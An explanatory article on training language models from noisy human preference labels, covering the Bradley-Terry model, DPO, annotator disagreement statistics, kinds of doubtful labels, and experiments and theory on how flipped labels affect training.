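# Learning preferences from noisy human feedback that arrives over time

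## How a model is trained on comparisons

Preference learning is a stage in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which judgements about answers shape how the model replies. Before that stage, a language model has mostly learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful. The introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a raw Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about Florida politics, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

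To turn a model into a usable assistant, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though one of the most popular methods doesn't use reinforcement learning.

The judgements are noisy because people misread, guess, hurry, disagree with each other and occasionally lie, and the record doesn't show which labels are wrong. Feedback also keeps arriving, from annotators in weekly batches and from users of live products, so a developer often has to decide how much to trust a label before the next ones come in.

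Comparisons are only part of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and code, developers now reward correct results directly. Lambert sees preference training as mostly for style and for subtle qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify. But many important answers, such as medical advice, are neither a matter of style nor easy for a program to check.

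### A preference pair

A user asks whether it is safe to take two common medicines together. Answer A is short and correct. It says no, because the two interact badly. Answer B is long, friendly and wrong. It praises the question, explains what each medicine does, and encourages the user to take them together.

An annotator reads two answers to a prompt, A and B, and picks A. The prompt, the answers and the pick make up a preference pair, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. An annotator in a hurry might well pick B, and then the pair goes into training with the roles reversed.

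"Chosen" means only that someone preferred the answer to the alternative. Lambert points out that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and the model can still learn from the label. What a pick means also depends on the instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while workers trying to provoke bad behaviour had instructions to pick the more harmful one. Treating picks from the harm task as approval would therefore reverse every label from that task.

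### Why comparisons, and from whom

People use a five-point scale differently, so scores are less consistent across annotators than comparisons, although a score seems simpler to ask for and holds more information. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods on expert judgements of aesthetics. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. With pairs, each person judges both items by the same standard, so much of that difference disappears. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared pairs, against 0.714 to 0.870 when they gave scores (1 would mean an identical order). The improvement is real but modest, since the two ranges overlap. Annotators also differed in how often they called a pair a tie, with rates from zero to 25.7%.

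In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons between pairs of one- to two-second clips. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested which kind of feedback worked better for training, using labels computed from the task's true reward instead of human ones. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

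Comparing answers side by side has drawbacks, however. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as evaluators, warns that the format amplifies small differences in tone and style, which are answer B's strengths. Comparisons can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. And choosing a winner doesn't record how much better it was. Some interfaces let people indicate this on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the result to a plain win before training on it.

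The labels come from several kinds of people, and increasingly from no person at all:

- **Paid annotators.** Developers often hire them through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract as about six weeks and $500,000, with data in weekly batches and more of the early batches going in the bin.
- **Experts.** For the medicine question, a pharmacist would be a far better judge than a random crowdworker, who might quite sincerely prefer B.
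- **Product users.** ChatGPT has shown people two candidate replies and asked them to choose, and other products collect a thumbs up or down on a single reply.
- **AI judges.** These are language models or reward models whose verdicts stand in for human labels or sit beside them. Lambert reports that most of the popular public datasets for this kind of training now come from models rating other models' answers, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows the exact mix.

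### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects picks to quality. Nearly everyone starts from one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden number, its reward r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

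Only the gap counts. Add ten to both rewards and every prediction stays the same, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

If the medicine answers really are one unit apart for a given pool of annotators, the model predicts that about 73 in every 100 will pick A and 27 will pick B. The frequency of B picks distinguishes a gap of 1 from a gap of 3. A minority label is therefore not necessarily an error, and deleting all such labels would make the answers look further apart than people actually find them.

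At large gaps the formula has the opposite problem, because it allows for too few mistakes. A gap of 5 implies that fewer than 1% of annotators will dissent, yet people press the wrong button on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers land on the worse option, so expected dissent at a gap of 5 rises to about 5.6%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) expresses the same idea as a flip rate, ε, which is the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the preference that the Bradley-Terry model generated. Answering at random 10% of the time amounts to an ε of 5%.

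In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise the more basic objection that how often people choose an answer does not measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling error to text with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry gives both improvements the same weight because people choose them equally often. Worse, most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody observes that frequency.

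They also prove that no training method using only picks can always find the most preferred model. For example, one model might win two prompts out of three on polish, while another fixes a critical medical error on the third. Picks alone favour the first model, even if annotators value the correction more. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6–10% more time per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on picks.

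That last test somewhat favors the winner, which had trained on the same kind of number, and no annotator actually paid anything. But Whitfill and Slocum also report gains on outside benchmarks. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of preferences, but it does not show that ordinary comparisons usually lead to the wrong model.

### From labels to a trained model

In the older, two-step route, developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and an answer. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. For one pair, the loss is 0.69 when both answers score equally, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

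The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Without a penalty, this would push the language model towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract one from the score. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. It keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

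Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the penalised problem above: the best model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, both answers share a prompt, and so the term cancels. What remains is the margin:

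m = β[log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer, given the prompt, and π_ref(chosen) is the probability that the reference copy gives to it. The terms for the rejected answer work the same way. The logarithm is the natural one, and β is a positive number that the developer sets; a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), the reward model's loss with the margin in place of the reward gap. (Chowdhury and colleagues write the bracket alone as h, so that m = βh.)

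At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The margin m is then only 0.14, and σ(m) is 53%. To reach m = 1, the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The probability of an answer is a product over all its words, so across a hundred words this factor comes to about 10% per word.

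A positive margin shows only that the model has moved toward the chosen answer relative to the reference, not that it now favours that answer, as people often assume. If the reference was a hundred times more likely to write the friendly wrong answer B than the correct A, and training cuts that to twenty times, the margin is positive (0.16 at the same β), but users will still mostly get B. The margin can also grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Lambert describes runs in which both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster.

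A negative margin means that the model has moved against the label. DPO then makes a larger adjustment, because it scales each update by σ(−m), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. This is sensible when the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label gets a large update when the model has moved against it.

Lambert interprets comparisons of the two methods as slightly favoring reinforcement learning over DPO. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run, and he thinks the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

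### Fixed, repeated and streaming collection

DPO in its original form learns from a fixed dataset. The pairs are all collected before training starts, so training can use them in any order and any number of times. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines this setting as one where the fitted model has no influence on the data.

Collecting all the comparisons before training can go badly, because a model changes as it trains and starts to produce things that nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues tried this with the game Pong. The resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. A chatbot can have a similar problem if the medicine pairs all came from an older model, because they may not include the sort of answer that the new one writes.

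Repeated rounds address this. Developers collect pairs, train the model, show the new model to annotators and collect again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. Later rounds can reuse old data. Meta began its Llama 2 training with 1.5 million public comparisons and, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), kept using them throughout. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tests a strict version of this approach, in which every round restarts from the initial weights and trains on all the data gathered so far. Shorter rounds give better results but require more complete retrainings, so the amount of computation soon becomes unmanageable.

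In a feedback stream, labels arrive in order and the model must use each one before the rest are known. The online method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* makes small updates to both the reward model and the language model as choices come in. Papers differ on what "online" means. Bai and colleagues use it for their weekly retraining, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* calls retraining at intervals "periodic" and reserves "online" for continuous updates.

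Labels can arrive over time whether or not the model being trained wrote the answers. A researcher can replay an old dataset one pair at a time, but the model did not write those answers and cannot affect which pairs come next. In a live system, the model writes the answers that annotators compare, so its training affects later comparisons. Suppose an early label wrongly favours a long, friendly answer. A developer with a fixed dataset can find the error later, correct it and train again from the start. In a live stream, the model may by then have shifted towards long, friendly answers, and the next annotator may be choosing between two of them.

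## What makes a preference label unreliable

In the medicine example, a developer who sees that an annotator picked answer B, the friendly one with the dangerous advice, will assume a mistake. Most doubtful labels are harder to diagnose. The annotator may have had no real preference, held one that other people don't share, or had to choose between two bad answers. A developer who treats all of these as errors will change labels that weren't wrong.

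### Five kinds of doubtful label

A *slip* is a label that the annotator would take back on a second look. They meant to press A and pressed B, or they skimmed B's warm opening and missed the bad advice. There is a correct label to recover here, namely A, and the recorded one is a flipped label in the strict sense. (Annotators who mislead on purpose are a separate problem, since they wouldn't take anything back.)

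A *near tie* is a pair whose answers are so close in quality that trivial things decide which one an annotator picks. The original medicine pair isn't a near tie, but it would be if both answers correctly said no, one with "don't take these together" and the other with "avoid combining these". An annotator might pick one today and the other tomorrow. The correct label is a tie, or a split near 50-50 across many annotators, and one forced choice can't record that.

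Suppose two answers to a medication question both correctly say no, but only one explains the interaction and tells the user to call a pharmacist. A nurse prefers the short answer, a worried parent prefers the long one, and each would make the same choice every time. This is a *stable disagreement*. Each person has a correct label, but the pair of answers doesn't have one until someone decides whose preference the model should learn.

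Some labels come from people *without a settled opinion*. Someone who has never thought about whether a brisk or a chatty tone is more "appropriate" for a medical warning will still choose one if the form requires an answer, but the label won't reflect a view they already held. This is different from not knowing the facts. An annotator who knows no pharmacology may also be guessing between the original A and B, but that pair has a correct label that a pharmacist could supply.

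Finally, some pairs can't be fixed by swapping the label. The prompt may be blank, or both answers may tell the user to take two medicines that are dangerous together. In the medicine example, either label trains the model to favour one piece of dangerous advice over another. The only accurate label for such pairs is "both are bad", and the developer has to drop the pair or get a better answer written.

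In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) rechecked the labels on 160 random pairs from Anthropic-HH, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues. Half the pairs were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. For each pair, three members of their lab judged whether the originally chosen answer was better, the rejected answer was better, both were good, or both were bad. By majority vote, they reversed the original label on 25% of pairs and called both answers bad on another 25%.

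The reversals may be mistakes or differences of taste between one crowdworker and three researchers. Even the example the researchers use to illustrate a mistake is debatable. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for "any others". The chosen answer offers to invent a custom board game, and the rejected one suggests dancing, the beach and cooking together. The rejected answer is probably better, but "others" could have meant other board games.

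Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliable labels: mistakes, subjective questions without enough context, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, harmful advice in both answers, and false or irrelevant content in both. Where the three relabellers disagreed, thresholds accounted for 37% of cases, criteria for 29%, subjectivity for 28% and mistakes for only 2%. The 2% figure is weak evidence of how common mistakes are in general, because three careful people would agree on a pair whose original label was clearly a mistake.

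When the relabellers agreed that both answers were bad, the most common reasons were harmful advice (39%) and misinformation or irrelevance (36%). In one pair, the user asked for help robbing a neighbour's house and both answers provided it. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to choose one answer as better. Other prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to guess the user's eye colour, gave them almost no basis for preferring either answer.

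### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, then p_e is 50% and kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators. The relabellers of Anthropic-HH had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, which is moderate agreement.

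Some labels are graded on a scale, from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". For these, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two labels, so on a five-point scale it is 1 for neighbouring labels and 16 for opposite extremes. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

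*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between individual annotators in two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences from those scores. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured different answers on 39% and 24% of pairs respectively, even after the researchers set aside pairs with nothing stronger than slight preferences. Near ties can't explain the 11% and 15% of all pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

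The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled the causes in another 50 pairs from each dataset, and agreed about as well as one could hope (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
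| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. The medicine pair would fall under "errors in the answers", since one annotator may spot the bad advice and another miss it. Only a minority of disagreements belong in that row, but they are the ones where a wrong label does the most harm. The inference to individual taste also has a gap. Annotators could plausibly disagree about length when one answer runs to 356 words and the other to 53, as with a question about gold and silver necklaces, but it doesn't follow that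 either annotator has a lasting taste for long or short answers.

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers to mental-health prompts, written by four language models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored eight qualities on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most over answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD, although the gap was only about 0.14 of a point.

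The raters agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure corrected for chance) of −0.203. Interviews showed that they disagreed because they used different standards. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that this more lenient rater gave a 4, the strict one gave 163 a 2.

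This evidence of stable disagreement is about as clear as any so far, but it comes from three people whom the researchers chose for their different backgrounds. They also gave scores, so some of their disagreement may come from one rater being stricter than another, and comparing pairs would remove that part.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reported that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. The human annotators' remaining 30% is an error rate only if the experts would have agreed with each other, which complicates treating expert labels as the correct answers.

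Kappa alone doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Suppose every pair has an obviously better answer, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Two annotators will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is 0.36 if the better answer appears equally often on the left and the right. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 80% of people firmly prefer one answer and 20% the other. Two people drawn at random will still agree 68% of the time, and kappa will still be 0.36, even though a fifth of the labels were wrong in the first case and none are wrong in this one. Asking everyone the same questions twice would distinguish the two cases, because annotators who make mistakes would match their own earlier picks only 68% of the time, while those with firm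 preferences would match them every time.

### Asking the same person again

Survey researchers have long known that people contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Philip Converse's 1964 work, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave close to random replies on several issues. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why people choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

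Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rated similar prompts consistently in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When one person had rated two very similar prompts, they counted a conflict if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator conflicted on 56.4% of such pairs and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

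The PRISM figure is less serious than it sounds, because the median counts each person once, however few pairs they rated. Pooled across all annotators, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) conflicted. Only 65 of those conflicts involved identical answers. The other 71 involved different answers, which annotators are meant to score differently.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases of conflicting ratings in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 conflicts to the lack of any underlying attitude, 14 to a preference constructed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the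 task, and 1 to a genuine but half-formed view.

They sorted these cases by reading them, and one criterion was whether the content could support a preference at all, so it's unsurprising that every conflict over a greeting went into the "no attitude" group. They also started from conflicts, so these numbers don't measure how common empty opinions are in general. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

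In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore doesn't simply average out. It's unclear whether the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will rarely contradict themselves, so filtering for consistency may partly select for annotators who give severe ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that people often have stable preferences between two concrete answers when one is clearly better, as is the case in much preference data.

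### Should developers filter out disagreement?

Many pipelines take the majority label and discard the pairs on which annotators split. The reasoning, which developers seldom write out, goes roughly like this:

1. For every pair, one answer is better by the standard that the model should learn.
2. Each annotator tries to report that answer and sometimes fails, independently of the others.
3. So whenever two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong.
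4. Wrong labels make the trained model worse.
5. A majority is right more often than a single annotator, and errors are most common where there is no clear majority.
6. Developers should therefore train on majority labels and drop contested pairs.

In the original medicine pair, answer A is better, so any annotator who picked B made a mistake. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

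But the second premise holds only if annotators' errors are independent, and they often aren't. If response B's friendly tone misleads most annotators into choosing it, filtering removes the label from the one person who read to the end.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors from human label variation. Errors come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a bad interface, while variation comes from real ambiguity and differences between people. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce the errors. They argue that the variation is worth keeping for its own sake, because a dataset that reduces everyone's judgments to one label presents a consensus that doesn't exist.

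*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself, with Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963, so a single "correct" answer leaves out one of the two histories. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority approval.

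That percentage can't show that the extra answers represent distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they rated, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have passed the same test. Evidence of distinct points of view has to come from the participants' written reasons. The 65% acceptance rate does show how much a forced choice leaves out.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels have no opinion behind them, which is a problem both for preserving every disagreement and for filtering. Whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 doesn't involve anyone's values, so a model that reproduced the spread in those scores would not be representing real opinions. The argument for filtering doesn't fit these labels either, because it assumes they are mistakes about which answer is better.

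The argument for filtering therefore holds for slips but not for stable disagreements, and a developer can't tell which is present just from seeing two people disagree. Xu and colleagues concede that telling error from variation is hard in practice. Showing a small share of pairs to the same annotators twice would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend something similar. But this wouldn't reveal differences in how annotators interpret the question. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, so both would look consistent while answering different questions.

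Keeping contested labels in the training data isn't enough to make a reward model reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

### Whose judgement the label records

Whether a label counts as an error also depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles, which developers rarely state explicitly.

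In the role he calls *extension*, annotators should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when hiring annotators. If the designers want medical warnings to be short, the parent who picks the long one has made an error, even if the choice was sincere, and the designers can overrule it.

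Annotators may instead provide *evidence* about something the designers don't know. To learn whether two medicines interact, the designers should ask pharmacists, and a dissenting label is probably wrong. But if they want to know how much explanation the public wants, the nurse and the parent can disagree without either label being wrong, because the disagreement shows how preferences vary. The mistake to worry about in that case is recruiting too many nurses, which would skew the estimate of what the public wants.

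The most demanding role is *authority*, in which a representative group decides how the model should behave, like a small legislature. The designers then can't discard the parent's label just because they disagree with it. A slip is still an error, because the parent didn't give the label they intended. Coyne also limits this authority to reasonable views of what counts as harmful, which would presumably exclude a preference for the dangerous advice in the original answer B.

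How to interpret the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers depends on the annotators' role. If company policy requires an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, the lenient scores are wrong. If the company wanted to know what psychiatrists think, both sets of scores are right, and their average reflects nobody's opinion. The role also affects what kappa means. High agreement is a sensible target when annotators are copying the designers or reporting facts, but there is no reason to expect it when they represent a divided public. In that case, hiring annotators who agree would distort the result.

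Annotators often can't tell which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not whose idea of "harmless" to apply. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement among annotators in this field. He proposes splitting the judgement up. A pharmacist could say whether the medicine answer is safe, the designers whether it fits their policy, and a representative group of users how much explanation they want. One click on "which is better?" mixes all three judgements, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

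## How wrong labels change the trained model

Researchers who study the effect of wrong labels usually assume that each pair of answers has one correct label, then add a rule for how often the recorded label differs from it. This assumption leaves out the question of whose judgement counts when people sincerely disagree, as when a nurse and a parent want different warnings. It also leaves out pairs in which both answers are bad.

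### Three noise models

With *uniform flips*, every label has the same probability ε of naming the worse answer, no matter how hard the two answers are to tell apart. At ε = 0.2, an annotator is as likely to pick the dangerous answer B over the correct A as to pick the slightly worse of two nearly identical warnings. In principle, uniform flips do limited damage. If 95% of people would prefer A, a flip rate of 20% lowers the recorded share to 77%, so a reward gap of 3 looks like a gap of 1.2. A stays ahead for any ε below 0.5.

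*Uncertain labels* are wrong mostly on pairs that are hard to call. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define them by adding a divisor, ω, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(correct label) = σ((r(better) − r(worse))/ω).

At ω = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At ω = 3, the label is correct 73% of the time when the reward gap is 3, and 52% of the time when the gap is 0.3. The model leaves out careless mistakes on easy pairs. It also leaves out shared misconceptions, because the better answer is always more likely to be chosen and would always win with enough votes.

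*Pair-dependent flips* allow for those misconceptions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair x its own flip rate, ε_x. If p is the probability that people truly prefer A, the probability that the record favours A is

(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p).

Suppose p is 90% but B's friendly tone misleads people so often that ε_x is 80%. The record then favours A only 26% of the time, and collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain.

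The labels would look the same if nobody made a mistake and only 26% of people preferred A, so a researcher has to make an assumption about what causes the flips. Xu, Ye and colleagues assume that the flip rate depends on the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's own margin. Their rule leaves out the annotator, so careful and careless annotators have the same flip rate on the same pair.

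### Why DPO is exposed

The slope of DPO's loss, −log σ(m), with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), so a training step on a pair pushes the model in proportion to

β σ(−m) [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

Here ∇ stands for the change to the model's parameters that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and σ(−m) is the pair's weight.

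Suppose the model has correctly learned to favour A over B by a margin of 3. A correct label on this pair has m = 3 and a weight of 0.05. A flipped label has m = −3 and a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much. This ratio is e³, and it grows with the margin, reaching nearly 150 at a margin of 5. Reward models have the same problem, because their loss has the same form.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that a pair with a low margin may be an informative hard example or a bad label, and that the margin alone doesn't distinguish them.

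Flipped labels don't have this advantage at the start, when every margin is 0 and every label weighs 0.5. The advantage grows as the model learns, until the flipped labels' combined weight equals that of the correct ones. With 100 pairs like the medicine pair, five of them with flipped labels, a margin of 3 in favour of the better answers gives the 95 correct labels a combined weight of 4.5 and the five flipped ones 4.8, so the margin falls back to about 2.9. If 20 of the labels are flipped, the margin settles near 1.4, so the model still favours the better answers, but less strongly.

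That calculation assumes the model treats all 100 pairs alike. A large model that sees the same pairs many times can instead memorise the exceptions, and some of what it memorises may carry over to similar prompts.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers don't know which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so they flip a known share of the labels, train a model and measure how much worse it gets. Each label is usually equally likely to be flipped, but real errors are not spread evenly. For example, annotators probably make more errors on long answers because there is more to read.

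Injected flips also add to the errors already in the data. If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, roughly the share that Yeh and colleagues reversed in their sample of Anthropic-HH, then the experiment's "0%" condition actually has 25% wrong labels. Flipping a random 20% of all labels brings the total to 35% rather than 45%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

In the best-known early experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its preference labels as correct (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024). They then corrupted those labels at rates from 5% to 50% and used DPO to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in dialogues. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts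 on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the answer T5-Large gave before preference training.

Their headline result, a 30-point drop in win rate from 10 percentage points more noise, occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30%, the same increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Xu, Ye and colleagues repeat the 30-point figure without the range, which makes DPO sound more fragile than the experiment found. Even with 45% noise, the trained models beat the models they started from more than half the time. They fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

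Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips, uncertain labels, and errors from a judge whose scores had random noise added. At the same overall noise rate, all three did about the same harm. Raising β to hold the model closer to its reference copy generally didn't help.

T5-Large was small even in 2024, but newer models also do clearly worse at moderate flip rates. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, from 32.1% to 25.1%. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a drop of 8.7% for DPO on the same benchmark at the same flip rate. In safety training, *CompassDPO* (2026) tested flip rates up to 30% and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) up to 40%. Both describe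 DPO as highly sensitive to flipped labels. All four papers propose a competing method, so the researchers had some incentive to choose conditions in which the ordinary methods struggle.

### When training survives the noise

Im and Li asked how well a model can perform after training on noisy labels for a limited number of steps. Most earlier theory assumed that training continues until the loss is near its minimum, which isn't how developers usually fine-tune language models.

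The analysis assumes a much simpler setting than a chatbot's. Each prompt is a point on a sphere, which is reasonable because the vectors that Llama models compute just before choosing a word nearly all have the same length. The prompts form two clusters, and each cluster has a different correct one-word answer, with no other answers possible. The number γ measures how tightly the points cluster, and 2φ is the angle between the cluster centres. N is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions (4,096 in Llama), and labels flip uniformly at rate ε. The proof tracks the model's last layer over a short period of training. The risk is the share of new pairs on which the margin is not positive.

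The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), that

risk ≤ c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), provided that ε ≤ 1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N/N)).

Here c is a constant, and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound on the risk. The risk is tiny as long as ε stays below the threshold. This threshold moves towards 50% as the dataset grows or the clusters tighten.

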